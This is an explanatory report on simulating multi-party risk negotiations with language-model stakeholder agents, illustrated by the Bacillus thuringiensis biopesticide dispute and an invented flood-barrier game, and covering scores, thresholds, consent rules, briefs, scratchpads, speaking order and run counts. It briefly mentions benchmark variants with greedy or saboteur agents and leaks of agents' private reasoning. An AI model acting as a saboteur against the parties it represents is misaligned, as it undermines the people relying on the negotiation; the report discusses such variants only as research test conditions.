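# Large language models as simulated stakeholders in multi-party risk negotiation

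## What risk negotiation is and why people simulate it

Risk negotiation is a way of deciding what to do about a hazard that several groups share. Regulators, producers, consumers and others bargain over how much of each risk they will accept, and in return for what. Researchers have recently begun to simulate these negotiations, with a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) speaking for each party. A simulation may turn up options nobody had thought of, or give a negotiator practice. Some users also hope to learn what the real parties would agree to, or even to avoid consulting them.

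### A dispute that a laboratory cannot settle

*Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) is a soil bacterium that kills insects. It makes protein crystals that open holes in an insect's gut lining when eaten. Growers spray it in place of chemical insecticides, which pollute, build up in people and wildlife, and kill useful insects along with harmful ones. According to *Assessing the authenticity and purity of a commercial Bacillus thuringiensis bioinsecticide* (2025), worldwide use of biopesticides grows by almost 10% a year.

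Bt is a concern because it belongs to the *Bacillus cereus* group, a well-known cause of food poisoning. Many Bt strains, including some that growers spray, carry genes for the same gut toxins, and the spores survive drying and food processing. *Update of the list of qualified presumption of safety (QPS)* (Allende, Alvarez‐Ordóñez and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the European Food Safety Authority, cites an estimate of 100,000 to a million spores per gram on vegetables just after spraying. In open fields the number falls by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 within five to fifteen days, then levels off at between a hundred and a thousand. It is unclear whether the number falls as far in greenhouses. One survey of tomatoes on sale in Belgium found Bt on 56% of 109 samples, at up to 130,000 per gram.

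Nobody knows exactly how many people this makes ill. Allende, Alvarez‐Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in a later *Update* from the same series, report a French estimate that the subspecies most common in sprays accounted for about 7.6% of food-poisoning outbreaks linked to the *B. cereus* group. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* lists 127 outbreaks and nine deaths caused by toxins from the whole group in 2024. If the French share held everywhere, which is far from certain, the subspecies would account for about ten of those outbreaks.

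Experts interpret this evidence differently. Fonnesbech Vogel (2020) reports in *Risk Assessment of Bacillus thuringiensis subsp. kurstaki strains for renewal in EU* that assessors from some member states disagreed at an EFSA meeting over a threshold of 100,000 bacteria per gram for the risk of food poisoning. Raymond (2023), a professor whose slides appear on the biocontrol industry association's website, argues that finding Bt in a patient with diarrhoea means very little because the bacterium is so common in food.

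Even if they did agree, the decision would still be open. Schwenk, Riegg and colleagues (2020), in *Enteropathogenic Potential of Bacillus thuringiensis Isolates from Soil, Animals, Food and Biopesticides*, found that strains from biopesticides were generally indistinguishable from other Bt in their tests and might endanger health. They still thought a ban unworkable, given Bt's advantages, and proposed labelling treated food. The European Commission renewed its approval of a strain called ABTS-351 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/998* (2023). Three years later, Allende and colleagues reported bacteria matching that strain and another commercial one on frozen berries in Swiss shops, and again declined to recommend Bt for EFSA's list of microorganisms presumed safe. The two decisions are compatible, since a microorganism that is off the list needs its own full safety assessment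 and may still pass it. But people would still have to decide how much residue to tolerate for a given reduction in chemical spraying, who pays for the monitoring and what goes on the label. Those choices depend on what people value, so more microbiology will not settle them.

### The six steps

In *Risk negotiation* (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 2024), Ehling-Schulz, Filter and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual procedure, in which risk managers put a question to assessors from a single discipline, who answer only for that discipline. A zero-tolerance rule for a germ in food would probably raise prices and waste, which harms people who can barely afford to eat, and it would not bring the risk to zero, yet it looks good when only one discipline assesses it. The sectors also lack a common unit of measurement. Doctors count years of healthy life lost, ecologists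 use an index of biodiversity, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

The article's remedy is to put a negotiation at the centre of risk analysis, in six steps:

1. **Round table.** The lead agency, or a team from several sectors, works out who has a stake and brings their representatives together.
2. **Problem formulation.** The representatives agree on the question and choose which disciplines will lead the assessment.
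3. **Assessment and valuation.** Risk assessors collect evidence on the several kinds of risk, compare possible actions and put a value on what each risk would cost.
4. **Negotiation.** The representatives look for a balanced solution within a fixed time and recommend an action.
5. **Communication and implementation.** They report back to their groups and carry out the measures.
6. **Evaluation.** Each group judges how the result has worked for its sector and can ask, through its representative, for a new round.

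Each party sets acceptable limits for each risk in that risk's own units, and the parties bargain within those limits instead of converting every risk to a common unit.

Ehling-Schulz and colleagues see room for AI in every step but the first. In step 4, always under human supervision, it could act as an artificial stakeholder or a mediator, or simulate the decision and suggest a settlement. They also call the choice of stakeholders a central challenge. Simulation is little help with this, because a group that the organisers forgot in step 1 has no agent in step 4. The article is a proposal and reports no trial. In *Tackling One Health Risks*, Fetsch, Savvateev and colleagues (2025) report such a trial, on Bt and on wild boar hunting.

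### The vocabulary of bargaining

Fetsch and colleagues borrow a definition from social psychology, in which negotiation is discussion between parties who perceive their interests as divergent and aim to agree on, among other things, the division of scarce resources or "the interpretation of facts". In the Bt dispute, for example, the meaning of 100,000 bacteria per gram is itself open to negotiation.

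A party's *position* is what it demands, and its *interests* are the reasons behind the demand. A farmer whose position is "no new rules on Bt" may have an interest in a crop that survives the summer and a price that covers the cost of growing it. The distinction matters because positions can clash even when interests do not. That farmer could accept stricter monitoring if somebody else paid for it.

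Negotiators make such a trade visible by breaking the dispute into *issues*, the points on which the parties differ, and listing a few *options* for settling each one. Monitoring, for example, is an issue whose options are strict, moderate and minimal monitoring. A *deal* picks one option for every issue.

Whether a party should accept a deal depends on what happens if it refuses. Negotiation teachers call this the *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*. For the farmer, it might be returning to chemical sprays or waiting for the regulator to impose something. A party with a good alternative can hold out for more. Simulations usually represent the alternative as a *threshold*. Each party privately gives points to every option, and the threshold is the lowest total at which it should sign. This simplification can cause problems because a total lets a gain on one issue make up for a loss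 on another, whereas a consumer group may refuse to compromise on labelling whatever it gains elsewhere. The organiser has to write such a requirement into the agent's instructions separately.

The rules of a negotiation matter as much as the parties' preferences. A party with a *veto* can block any deal that falls below its threshold, even if every other party accepts it. The food safety authority had a veto in the Bt trial, to mimic existing legal policy. Parties with similar interests may form a *coalition* and press the remaining one. This happens easily with three parties, and Fetsch and colleagues found two parties aligned against the third in both of their disputes. A deal is *feasible* if it meets the thresholds of all the parties whose consent the rules require. If no feasible deal exists, the negotiation should end in an *impasse*, and a simulation that ends in agreement has gone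 wrong. People also reach an impasse when a feasible deal exists, because of mistrust, bad tactics or lack of time.

### From role-play to language models

Simulated negotiation is much older than language models. In a role-play exercise, people take the parts of the parties, each with a confidential sheet of instructions, and bargain for an afternoon. Organisers use people because they argue, bluff and take offence. But the exercise takes up the participants' time, and an organiser who wanted to know whether the outcome was typical would have to reassemble the group many times. By the second session, the participants would also know each other's instructions.

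Agent-based models avoid that cost. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (Vanhée et al., 2025) describes them as computer models in which individual agents representing people or organisations interact by specified rules, so that larger patterns emerge from many small decisions. A modeller could write "the farmer accepts any offer above 60 points, and lowers that figure by two each round", run the model ten thousand times, change one number and run it again. Anyone can read the rule and see why the farmer accepted. But such an agent cannot take in an argument or propose an option that its programmer left out. The model therefore omits much of what happens in a real negotiation, such as attaching a condition to a concession or finding new wording that both sides can accept.

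A *language model* is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes whole replies by repeating this prediction. Each token is usually chosen partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different conversations. A model trained only on raw text will continue any document in almost any voice. Developers then apply *post-training*, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and stays polite. Almost everyone who simulates a stakeholder, even an angry one, starts from such an assistant.

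A *system prompt* is text that the organiser places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave throughout. In a simulated negotiation, it contains the *brief*, which describes who the party is, what it wants and what it will not accept. An *agent* here is a language model together with the software that gives it the conversation so far, prompts it for its next move and acts on the answer. Some agents also have a memory or web search. In this report, a *stakeholder agent* is a model that speaks and decides for one party, and a *run* is one negotiation from first proposal to end. The agents in a run are often copies of one model with different briefs.

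Vanhée and colleagues point out that language models can produce plausible behaviour in loosely structured situations where nobody could write all the rules, but that they lack consistent internal logic or goals, and that the reasons for their decisions are hard to trace. The farmer's rule in the older model was crude, but it stayed the same in every round. Many designs therefore keep some parts of the older models. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built the scored game that the Bt trial reuses, in which agents talk freely but every deal has a numerical score. In the tournament of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models bargained in a small market alongside rule-based, optimising and machine-learned negotiators, and ordinary software restricted all of them to the same legal moves.

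### Four uses, and what each one demands

People want quite different things from these simulations, and a set-up that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

The most modest purpose is **finding issues and options**. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), each agent has a role, such as software engineer, and receives input only from its neighbours in a network, while a moderator agent processes each round's output. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) describes a tool that sorts the parties to a conflict by position and influence, so that a negotiator can spot likely allies and adversaries. For this purpose, the simulation need not resemble real people very closely, because somebody reads the list and can discard a silly suggestion in a minute. Omissions are more dangerous because nobody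 sees them. The humanitarian tools gave stable answers when the researchers submitted identical prompts 30 times, but a tool can be consistent and still leave out the same militia every time. Vanhée and colleagues warn that language models may under-represent minority perspectives and miss differences in power.

**Rehearsal** requires more of the agents, since the user learns from how they behave as well as from what they mention. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025) describes a land-use prototype in which a person with knowledge of the field joined a set of institutional agents as the "research supplier", the only party with access to the data on which the others built their arguments. Playing this role is a good way to learn what it is like to control access to information. Fetsch and colleagues suggest preparing by reading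 the stored conversations to see which strategies worked and which points stayed unsolved. For either method to help, the agents must defend their interests about as stubbornly as real opponents would, because a negotiator who has practised against weak opponents will expect concessions in the real negotiation. The simulated outcomes need not occur in realistic proportions, though, and real opponents will soon correct a wrong impression, even if the correction is painful.

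**Forecasting** lacks that protection because its purpose is to guide action before the real talks take place. An organiser runs the simulation many times and counts the endings, which gives an *outcome distribution*. Suppose 80 runs in 100 end with moderate monitoring. That figure describes the behaviour of a model given certain briefs. Treating it as an 80% chance in the world would require knowing that earlier simulations of the same kind had matched the frequencies of real outcomes, and most risk negotiations happen only once. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that simulated policy effects are hard to validate because large-scale checks in the real world are immensely costly and complicated. Simulated stakeholders can also be implausibly cooperative. In a transcript from *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian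 Illusion* (2025), simulated residents discussing a wetland restoration offer, in successive turns, parish volunteers, a first-aid station, a water tank from the firehouse, and then snacks, garden gloves and a salsa playlist. Real public meetings rarely go this smoothly, so the transcript would be a doubtful basis for planning a budget.

The most demanding use is **standing in for absent parties**, where the agent's answer replaces consultation. It has all the requirements of a forecast, but for the groups about whom good evidence is scarcest. Wang and colleagues cite comparisons in which language models simulated people much more accurately in American settings than in Japan or South Africa, and attribute this to training text that is mostly English and Western. Even if an agency correctly predicts what fruit pickers would accept, it has not obtained their agreement, and the pickers have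 had no chance to change their minds, bargain for something better or hold anyone to the result. Ehling-Schulz and colleagues expect risk negotiation to build trust because stakeholders take part throughout, and a stand-in cannot provide that participation. An agent for the pickers may still be better than no representation, provided that those present treat the points it raises as questions to ask the pickers themselves.

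## Setting up the game and the agents

The scored game that the Bt trial reuses began as Harborco, an exercise for teaching negotiation that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* adapts it for language models. In this version, a company wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen and has to bargain with the ministry that would subsidise it, an environmental group, a trade union, the city's governor, and neighbouring cities that expect to lose tourists. The six parties disagree about five issues: the government grant (four options), the location of the buildings (three), the environmental impact (three), compensation for the neighbouring cities (five), and preference for union members in hiring (four). This gives 720 possible deals.

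Party *i*'s score for a deal is the sum of the points it privately gives to the five options in it:

*Sᵢ*(deal) = *sᵢ*(grant) + *sᵢ*(location) + *sᵢ*(environment) + *sᵢ*(compensation) + *sᵢ*(hiring)

The highest possible total is 100. A deal suits a party if *Sᵢ*(deal) ≥ *τᵢ*, where *τᵢ* is the party's threshold. A feasible deal must suit at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto. About 55 of the 720 deals are feasible, and 12 of those suit all six parties.

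To turn a real dispute into such a game, a designer has to choose, roughly in this order, the issues and options, the scores and thresholds, the consent rule, the briefs, the agents' memory, the speaking order and the number of runs. An invented dispute, small enough to check by hand, shows how much the early decisions matter.

### Issues and options

Suppose a town wants a barrier against river floods. The barrier would take land from farmers and water from a marsh that conservationists look after. The three parties disagree about the barrier's height, which can be low (A1), medium (A2) or high (A3), and about the farmers' compensation, which can be small (B1), medium (B2) or large (B3). These options give nine possible deals.

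The list of options limits which deals the simulation can reach. Agents may talk about anything, but the software scores only the listed options, so if nobody listed a movable barrier, no run will end with one. An organiser looking for new ideas should let the agents talk freely first and write the list afterwards. Even with a long list, a computer can check thousands of deals in a moment, but somebody has to decide what every option is worth to every party, and those judgements become less reliable as the list grows.

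The outcome also depends on whether the issues allow a compromise. Parties can split the difference on a sum of money, but a choice between two building sites may offer no middle option. A game in which every issue is a sum of money is likely to produce moderate outcomes whatever the agents are like.

A language model can draft the scenario, but somebody who knows the dispute should check it. The original team had a model write three further games and then assigned the scores by hand. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, one of two attempts to reproduce the work, gave GPT-4 the same drafting prompt ten more times and got ten construction projects. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the model produced other kinds of dispute, including one over a military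 budget and another over planning a conference.

### Scores and thresholds

Scores should come from the parties or from people who know them well. It is easier to start by asking how much each issue matters to them, because asking "how many points is a medium barrier worth to you?" rarely works. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), participants divided 100 points among the issues before role-playing a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Farmers negotiating over the barrier might give 60 points to compensation and 40 to height. The organiser then gives their favourite option on each issue all of that issue's points and their least favourite zero, and only has to ask where the options in between fall.

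Here are the invented scores. The conservationists prefer small compensation because they would like the money to go to the marsh.

| | A1 low | A2 medium | A3 high | B1 small | B2 medium | B3 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Farmers | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 |
| Conservationists | 70 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

Adding the points gives each party's total for each of the nine deals, in the order town, farmers, conservationists:

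| | B1 small | B2 medium | B3 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 low | 40, 40, 100 | 25, 75, 85 | 0, 100, 70 |
| A2 medium | 80, 25, 75 | **65, 60, 60** | 40, 85, 45 |
| A3 high | 100, 0, 30 | 85, 35, 15 | 60, 60, 0 |

If every party has a threshold of 55 and all three must consent, only A2B2, a medium barrier with medium compensation, is feasible. The scores make some options unacceptable to a party even though no explicit rule excludes them. The town gets nothing for a low barrier and at most 40 points for compensation, so it can never accept A1. Similarly, the conservationists can never accept A3, and the farmers can never accept B1. That leaves a medium barrier with medium or large compensation. With large compensation, the town gets only 40 points and the conservationists 45, both below the threshold.

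If the town's threshold drops to 40 and the conservationists' to 45, A2B3 also becomes feasible, and the farmers can hold out for another 25 points. Lowering only one threshold would change nothing. Organisers usually know less about the thresholds than about any other number in the game, because real negotiators have good reason to hide them. It therefore makes sense to run the game with several plausible sets of thresholds and see whether the endings change.

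In the sports-zone game, Abdelnabi's team raised the thresholds so that the number of feasible deals fell from 55 to 30 and then to 17. The share of runs in which GPT-4 agents reached a feasible deal fell with it, from 81% to 65% and then to 30%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found the same tendency with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. An agreement rate therefore depends heavily on the thresholds the organiser chose, and it means little to a reader who does not know them.

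Whether a deal must reach or exceed a party's threshold can decide the result. A2B3 gives the town exactly 40 and the conservationists exactly 45, so it would fail if deals had to exceed the threshold. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found this inconsistency in the original work, where the text says "exceed" but the code accepts equality. They also found that the code always lowered the company's threshold by 10 points, although the company's brief offers those points only as a bonus for unanimous agreement. The other reproduction, García, Hájková and colleagues' *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), reports a bug in the code that analyses the games, and gives a count of 77 feasible deals instead of 55. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reproduced the original 55. The 10-point discount might explain the difference, but either way an organiser should list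 the feasible deals with a separate short program before running any agents.

The same list will show whether adding up points has made absurd deals acceptable. In the sports-zone game, the environmental group gives 55 points to improving the local environment, 45 to building on land and nothing to the other three issues. Its threshold is 50, so it would accept building freely out at sea, its least favourite location, as long as the company also paid for environmental improvements. Some real groups would take that deal, but others would be furious at the suggestion. Somebody who knows the group can judge whether it would really accept a few of the odder deals on the list.

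### Who has to consent

With thresholds still at 55, letting any two of the three parties approve the barrier raises the number of feasible deals from one to five: A1B2, A1B3, A2B1, A2B2 and A3B3. If the town also has a veto, the two deals with a low barrier are no longer feasible. The remaining three include A3B3, the high barrier with large compensation, which is worth nothing to the conservationists.

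Where the law or an institution's statutes already settle who must agree, the organiser should use that rule. Otherwise it is worth trying more than one rule, because the choice can affect the outcome more than anything the agents say. Unanimity also becomes harder as the number of parties grows. When Abdelnabi's team removed parties from the sports-zone game and changed nothing else, GPT-4 agents satisfied every remaining party in 90% of runs with three parties, 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with all six. Leaving out a minor party to get cleaner results makes the simulated negotiation easier than the real one.

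### Writing the briefs

Each brief in the sports-zone game has a public part and a private part. The public part is the same for everyone and describes the project, the parties and the options. The company's private part ranks the issues by importance and gives a reason for each set of scores. The grant ranks first, scoring 35 points for £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion, 20 for £1 billion and 0 for no grant. The company must keep these scores secret, but it may tell the others which options matter to it. The reasons are as important as the scores, because an agent that knows only that an option is worth 23 points has no arguments to make for it. These reasons can come from published statements, experts or, as in some later trials, interviews with the people concerned.

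The brief also sets how cooperative the agent should be. In the standard version of the sports-zone game, each party reads that any deal above its threshold is better than none and that it is "very open to any compromise". At each turn, it is also instructed to be flexible and empathetic and to seek a balanced agreement. A high agreement rate is therefore unsurprising. The game's variants with a greedy party or a saboteur differ from the standard version mainly in these few sentences.

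Agents can also be given more moderate temperaments. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a related game with two kinds of honest party. One treats any deal as a success if it passes the party's threshold and protects its main priorities. The other aims higher than its threshold and concedes only after seeing evidence that the other parties are unlikely to offer more. The second is probably the better opponent for a rehearsal. The organiser should include the wording of the chosen brief next to the results, because readers cannot judge the agents' cooperation without knowing how much of it the brief required.

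The public text of the sports-zone game mentions that the environmental group worries about seals and whales and that the neighbouring cities are asking for money. Some information like this is realistic, since real negotiators know roughly what their opponents want. But before anyone had spoken, GPT-4 correctly guessed the other parties' favourite options 61% of the time, against 42% for the older GPT-3.5. This turned out to be a serious weakness of the game, because agents have little reason to listen to each other if they can work out most of the answer from the rules.

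If a scenario uses real names, a model that has read about the dispute may also reproduce how it ended instead of negotiating. *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of AI mediators, builds its scenarios from real conflicts and keeps their structure, such as who depends on whom and who has leverage, but replaces the names of all people, places, laws and agencies. However, the model then can't use what it knows about the real organisations, which a rehearsal may need. An organiser with a real dispute could run both versions and compare them.

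### What the agents remember and write in private

A language model has no memory of earlier turns except what the software includes in its prompt. In the sports-zone game, the software gives the agent its brief, the six most recent public messages, and the plan it wrote on its previous turn. The agent then writes a scratchpad that no other party sees, a public message of two or three sentences with a proposed deal, and a new private plan.

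A window of six messages holds an average of one per party, so an agent sees an offer made eight messages ago only if somebody has repeated it or written it in a plan. The window was short partly out of necessity, because Llama 2, one of the models in the original tests, could read only about 4,000 tokens at once. Most of the models that García and colleagues tried could read about 128,000, so an organiser can now usually include the whole conversation, and should do so if early promises are supposed to count. A shorter window is cheaper and keeps the transcript from overwhelming the brief, but it simulates parties with very poor memories. Alternatively, the agent can record offers and concessions in a structured notebook as they happen.

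The agents' notes must also stay private. The original software relied on the model to put markers around its scratchpad and its public message. When a model left them out, everybody received the whole reply, including its secret reasoning. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues attributed most of the leaks they saw to this problem. García and colleagues found such formatting errors in about 46% of messages from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in none from the larger models. They handle the private steps separately from the public message, so that a formatting error cannot reveal anything.

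Abdelnabi's team tested different combinations of steps for the agent to carry out in its scratchpad: calculating its score for each recent proposal, inferring what the others prefer, drafting three candidate deals before choosing one, and planning its next move. With GPT-4, the share of runs that ended in a feasible deal, meaning one acceptable to at least five parties including both veto holders, ranged from 15% to 81% depending on the combination. The table shows these figures beside the same measure from the two reproductions, which used newer models.

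| Steps in the scratchpad | GPT-4, original | GPT-4o mini, García and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 | 65 | 95 |
| All | 15 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| All except candidates | 45 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| All except candidates and planning | 28 | 70 | 45 | 80 |
| All except candidates and past scores | 81 | 80 | 55 | 90 |
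| Choosing a deal and planning only | 60 | 70 | 55 | 90 |

GPT-4 did worst when it used all the steps. When it listed candidate proposals, it tended to pick the one that scored best for itself, and leaving out the list made its proposals more accommodating. Planning and thinking about the other parties' preferences both helped it.

This is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the pattern has not carried over well to other models. García and colleagues still thought the steps were worthwhile. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of steps and found that GPT-4o mini did best with none, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed between 80% and 95% whichever steps they included. With no steps, GPT-4o mini scored 30% in one reproduction and 65% in the other. Both teams had to reconstruct the prompts because the originals were unavailable. They also used only 10 and 20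 runs, so chance could explain much of the gap.

The best scratchpad for one model is evidently a poor predictor of the best one for another, and the best model in one game may do badly in the next. In tests by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, Mistral-Small reached a feasible deal in 80% of runs of the sports-zone game but in none of the runs of another game with a similar number of feasible deals. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, reached feasible deals in 90% and 95% of runs of the sports-zone game, so that game is now largely too easy to test current models. An organiser should try two or three prompts with the chosen model in the actual scenario, and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one prompt.

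### Who speaks first and who closes

The company opens the sports-zone negotiation by proposing its own ideal deal. The six agents then each speak four times, in a new random order each time through, for a total of 24 turns (the original calls each turn a round). Finally, the company proposes an official deal, which passes or fails.

Going first is an advantage in several other settings. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggled over a camera, and a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. The average price was lower when the buyer opened. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two weaker models and one stronger model discuss multiple-choice questions. When the two sides began with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it adopted the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that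 model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The size of this effect may not carry over to negotiation, which has no right answer. Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. In *CalBench* (2026), agents arranged meetings while trying to reveal no more of their calendars than necessary, and the first speaker revealed about a quarter more than later speakers did, by the study's privacy measure.

If the real procedure fixes who opens, for example because an applicant has to submit a proposal or a ministry publishes a draft, the simulation should follow it. If not, each party should open in an equal share of the runs. Otherwise the organiser may attribute a success to the farmers' arguments when it came from their place in the speaking order.

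The choice of which agent makes the final proposal is even more important. In the sports-zone game it is the company, and García and colleagues pointed out that the other five agents never vote. The software compares the company's final proposal with each party's threshold and records acceptance automatically. The other agents can only try to influence the company, which is free to ignore them.

García and colleagues tested whether negotiation made a difference by giving GPT-4o mini the company's brief, letting it reason once alone, and asking for a final deal. It found a feasible deal in 90% of runs, compared with 80% when all six agents negotiated. With ten runs each, that is a difference of one run, so the negotiation added nothing measurable. The researchers argue that the game mostly tests whether a model can infer a reasonable compromise from the rules. In nearly all the feasible deals,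 no party could gain without another losing, so after finding one, the agents had little left to improve together.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also compared language model agents with a simple routine that uses no language model. In the routine, each party in turn takes the current deal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time, until the deal meets its own threshold. In the sports-zone game, the routine reached a feasible deal in 63% of runs and satisfied all six parties in 47%. GPT-4o mini agents reached a feasible deal in 55% and satisfied all six parties in 5%. Some of the agents' conversations may still be useful to read, but a good agreement rate is not evidence that they negotiated well. Anyone who builds a game with a single closing party should also run that party alone, and redesign the game if it does just as well.

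The alternative is to let the agents vote. In the game by Sarker and colleagues, a different one of the five parties proposes a complete deal each round. The other four vote simultaneously and give public reasons. The first deal with four supporters, counting the proposer, ends the talks. An agent can refuse a deal it should accept according to its scores, or accept one below its threshold, and the organiser learns something from either mistake. But the software must record acceptances below the threshold separately, or a deal that falls below one party's threshold will count as a success. This design also favours the first tolerable proposal.

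Some games use a mixed form. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), one party makes an opening offer, two others reply with simultaneous counteroffers, and the first then chooses the only offer that goes to a vote. This procedure resembles that of a regulator who consults, drafts and then needs approval. The votes stand even if a representative votes against its own interest. Automatic acceptance is good enough for testing whether a proposer can find a feasible deal, but studying how the parties themselves behave requires real votes.

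The organiser also has to decide when the talks end and how much to penalise delay. Many of these games have no such penalty, so an agent loses nothing by repeating itself until the last turn. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining in supply chains, did penalise delay. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases but took about three rounds, where perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. They achieved 95% of the possible gains from trade before the penalty was deducted, but only 66% after. If a flood season or an expiring permit puts pressure on the real parties, the scores should fall with every round.

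### How many runs

The original team ran each experiment 20 times, and García and colleagues ran theirs ten times. These samples are too small to estimate agreement rates precisely. If 16 of 20 runs end in agreement, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 58% to 92%. With 80 agreements in 100 runs, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Small batches can also miss rare outcomes. If talks collapse in one run out of 20 on average, a batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no collapse, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

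A handful of runs is enough for reading transcripts and collecting ideas. Comparing two designs, such as a veto and a majority rule, takes many more unless the organiser makes the comparison efficient. *Vetoes and missed agreements* drew 60 new games for each experiment and played them in pairs, using the same random seed for the proposer within each pair to reduce the effect of chance on the comparison. The researchers also fixed the cases, the main comparison and the treatment of missing data before collecting any data, which is good practice because it is easy to find an interesting pattern in a hundred transcripts afterwards.

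Running the simulation more times only helps if the runs can differ. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. Abdelnabi's team used zero to make their results reproducible, so their runs varied mainly because the speaking order was shuffled. When García and colleagues had one model play the company alone, with no other speakers to shuffle, it gave the same answer every time. If the outcomes vary little at temperature zero, the settings may be the only reason. It is better to vary the temperature, the speaking order and the wording of the briefs, and record which changes affect the outcome.

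Some runs will break down, and the organiser should decide in advance how to count them. García and colleagues could not extract a deal from 60% of the runs with their smallest model. In the original code, if the company's final proposal was unreadable, the software used its last readable one, which inflated the success rate. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected this. A breakdown is a fault in the simulation and gives no information about the dispute, so it should be counted separately from agreements and impasses.

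### Ranked aims and red lines

Many stakeholders will refuse to put numbers on what they care about, or will invent numbers to please the organiser, but they can usually say what matters most and what they would never accept. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) writes its briefs this way, as a ranked list of objectives and some red lines. Agents see the last five turns and have at most 15 turns in all. A fixed rule classifies the endings.

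In the barrier dispute, the town would say that it will never accept a low barrier, the conservationists would rule out a high one, and the farmers would rule out small compensation. These red lines are far easier to collect than 18 scores and three thresholds, and they eliminate seven of the nine deals, but they can't distinguish between the remaining two. A medium barrier with large compensation crosses nobody's red line, yet with thresholds of 55 both the town and the conservationists should refuse it. An agent given only a ranking knows which issue comes first, but not how much it would need to gain on the second issue to make up for a loss on the first.

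Without scores there is also no list of feasible deals, so an impasse could mean either that no acceptable deal existed or that the agents missed one. *Diversity Without Fidelity* addresses this by running five hand-written bargaining strategies, without a language model, through the same software. Some of them reached agreement, which showed that the set-up allowed it. A practical compromise is to give the agents ranked aims and red lines, and to keep a rough set of scores hidden from them for judging the outcomes. The agents then have natural briefs, and the organiser can still spot a deal that a party should have refused.

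### Negotiations made of binding steps

All these games treat every offer as provisional until the end, but parties often reach real agreements in stages. For example, a ministry funds monitoring in spring, the growers accept labelling in autumn, and neither can easily go back. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a game for this case in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, drawing partly on interviews with humanitarian negotiators.

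In their game each player has a list of actions it could commit to, and a commitment, once made, is permanent. Goals depend on commitments, often from several players. Some goals count in proportion to how many of the required commitments exist, and others count only when all of them do. Each player gives every goal a positive, negative or zero value, and its payoff at the end is

payoff = sum over all goals of (value of the goal × share of it achieved)

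On each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes a set of new commitments for the two of them. The partner accepts if it expects to end up no worse off. In the version the researchers tested, every player knows the others' values.

The difficulty is judging a half-finished agreement. Suppose a bundle contains one goal worth 30 points to each player and another worth 10 to the proposer and minus 25 to the partner. The partner would gain 5 points by accepting, but could probably refuse and get the 30 points later without losing 25, because the first goal benefits both players. The researchers call this a poison pill. The sports-zone game has no direct equivalent, because its parties can drop a bad clause at any time before the final proposal.

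The benchmark includes games built from position papers, which makes it interesting to anyone who has consultation responses to analyse. The papers come from an exercise in which people played countries in a climate negotiation, so they are realistic but are not actual government policy. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracted from each paper what the party wanted and what it wanted to avoid. The model then merged similar wishes into a common list of goals, rated each party's attitude to each goal on a five-step scale, listed the actions each party could take, and matched the actions to the goals. The resulting games have 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds.

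Benac and colleagues repeated the whole extraction five times on the same papers to see how stable it was. On a scale where 1 means identical, the lists of actions had an average similarity of 0.96, but the lists of goals only 0.79. So the same documents can produce noticeably different accounts of what the dispute is about. The parties themselves, or at least somebody who knows them, should read the list of goals before anyone plays the game.

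Language models built these games but did not play them. The players in the tests were game solvers, which are programs that search through possible moves. Two machine-learning methods also played some of the generated games. The solvers differed in how they valued an unfinished agreement, and none was best in every kind of game. One assumed that others would carry out harmful plans whenever it suited them, so it secured its own gains early. It did best in the climate games, raising the players' combined payoff by about 27 points compared with no negotiation. A more cautious solver assumed that its good outcomes would happen anyway and guarded only against new harms. It lowered the combined payoff in those games by about 83 points, though the figure varied widely between games. In competitive games with many penalties and poison pills, the cautious solver did better and the other did very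 badly. It is not yet known how stakeholder agents would handle binding steps, and an organiser who adopts this design should first check whether they detect a poison pill.

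## A trial from start to finish: a biopesticide and wild boar

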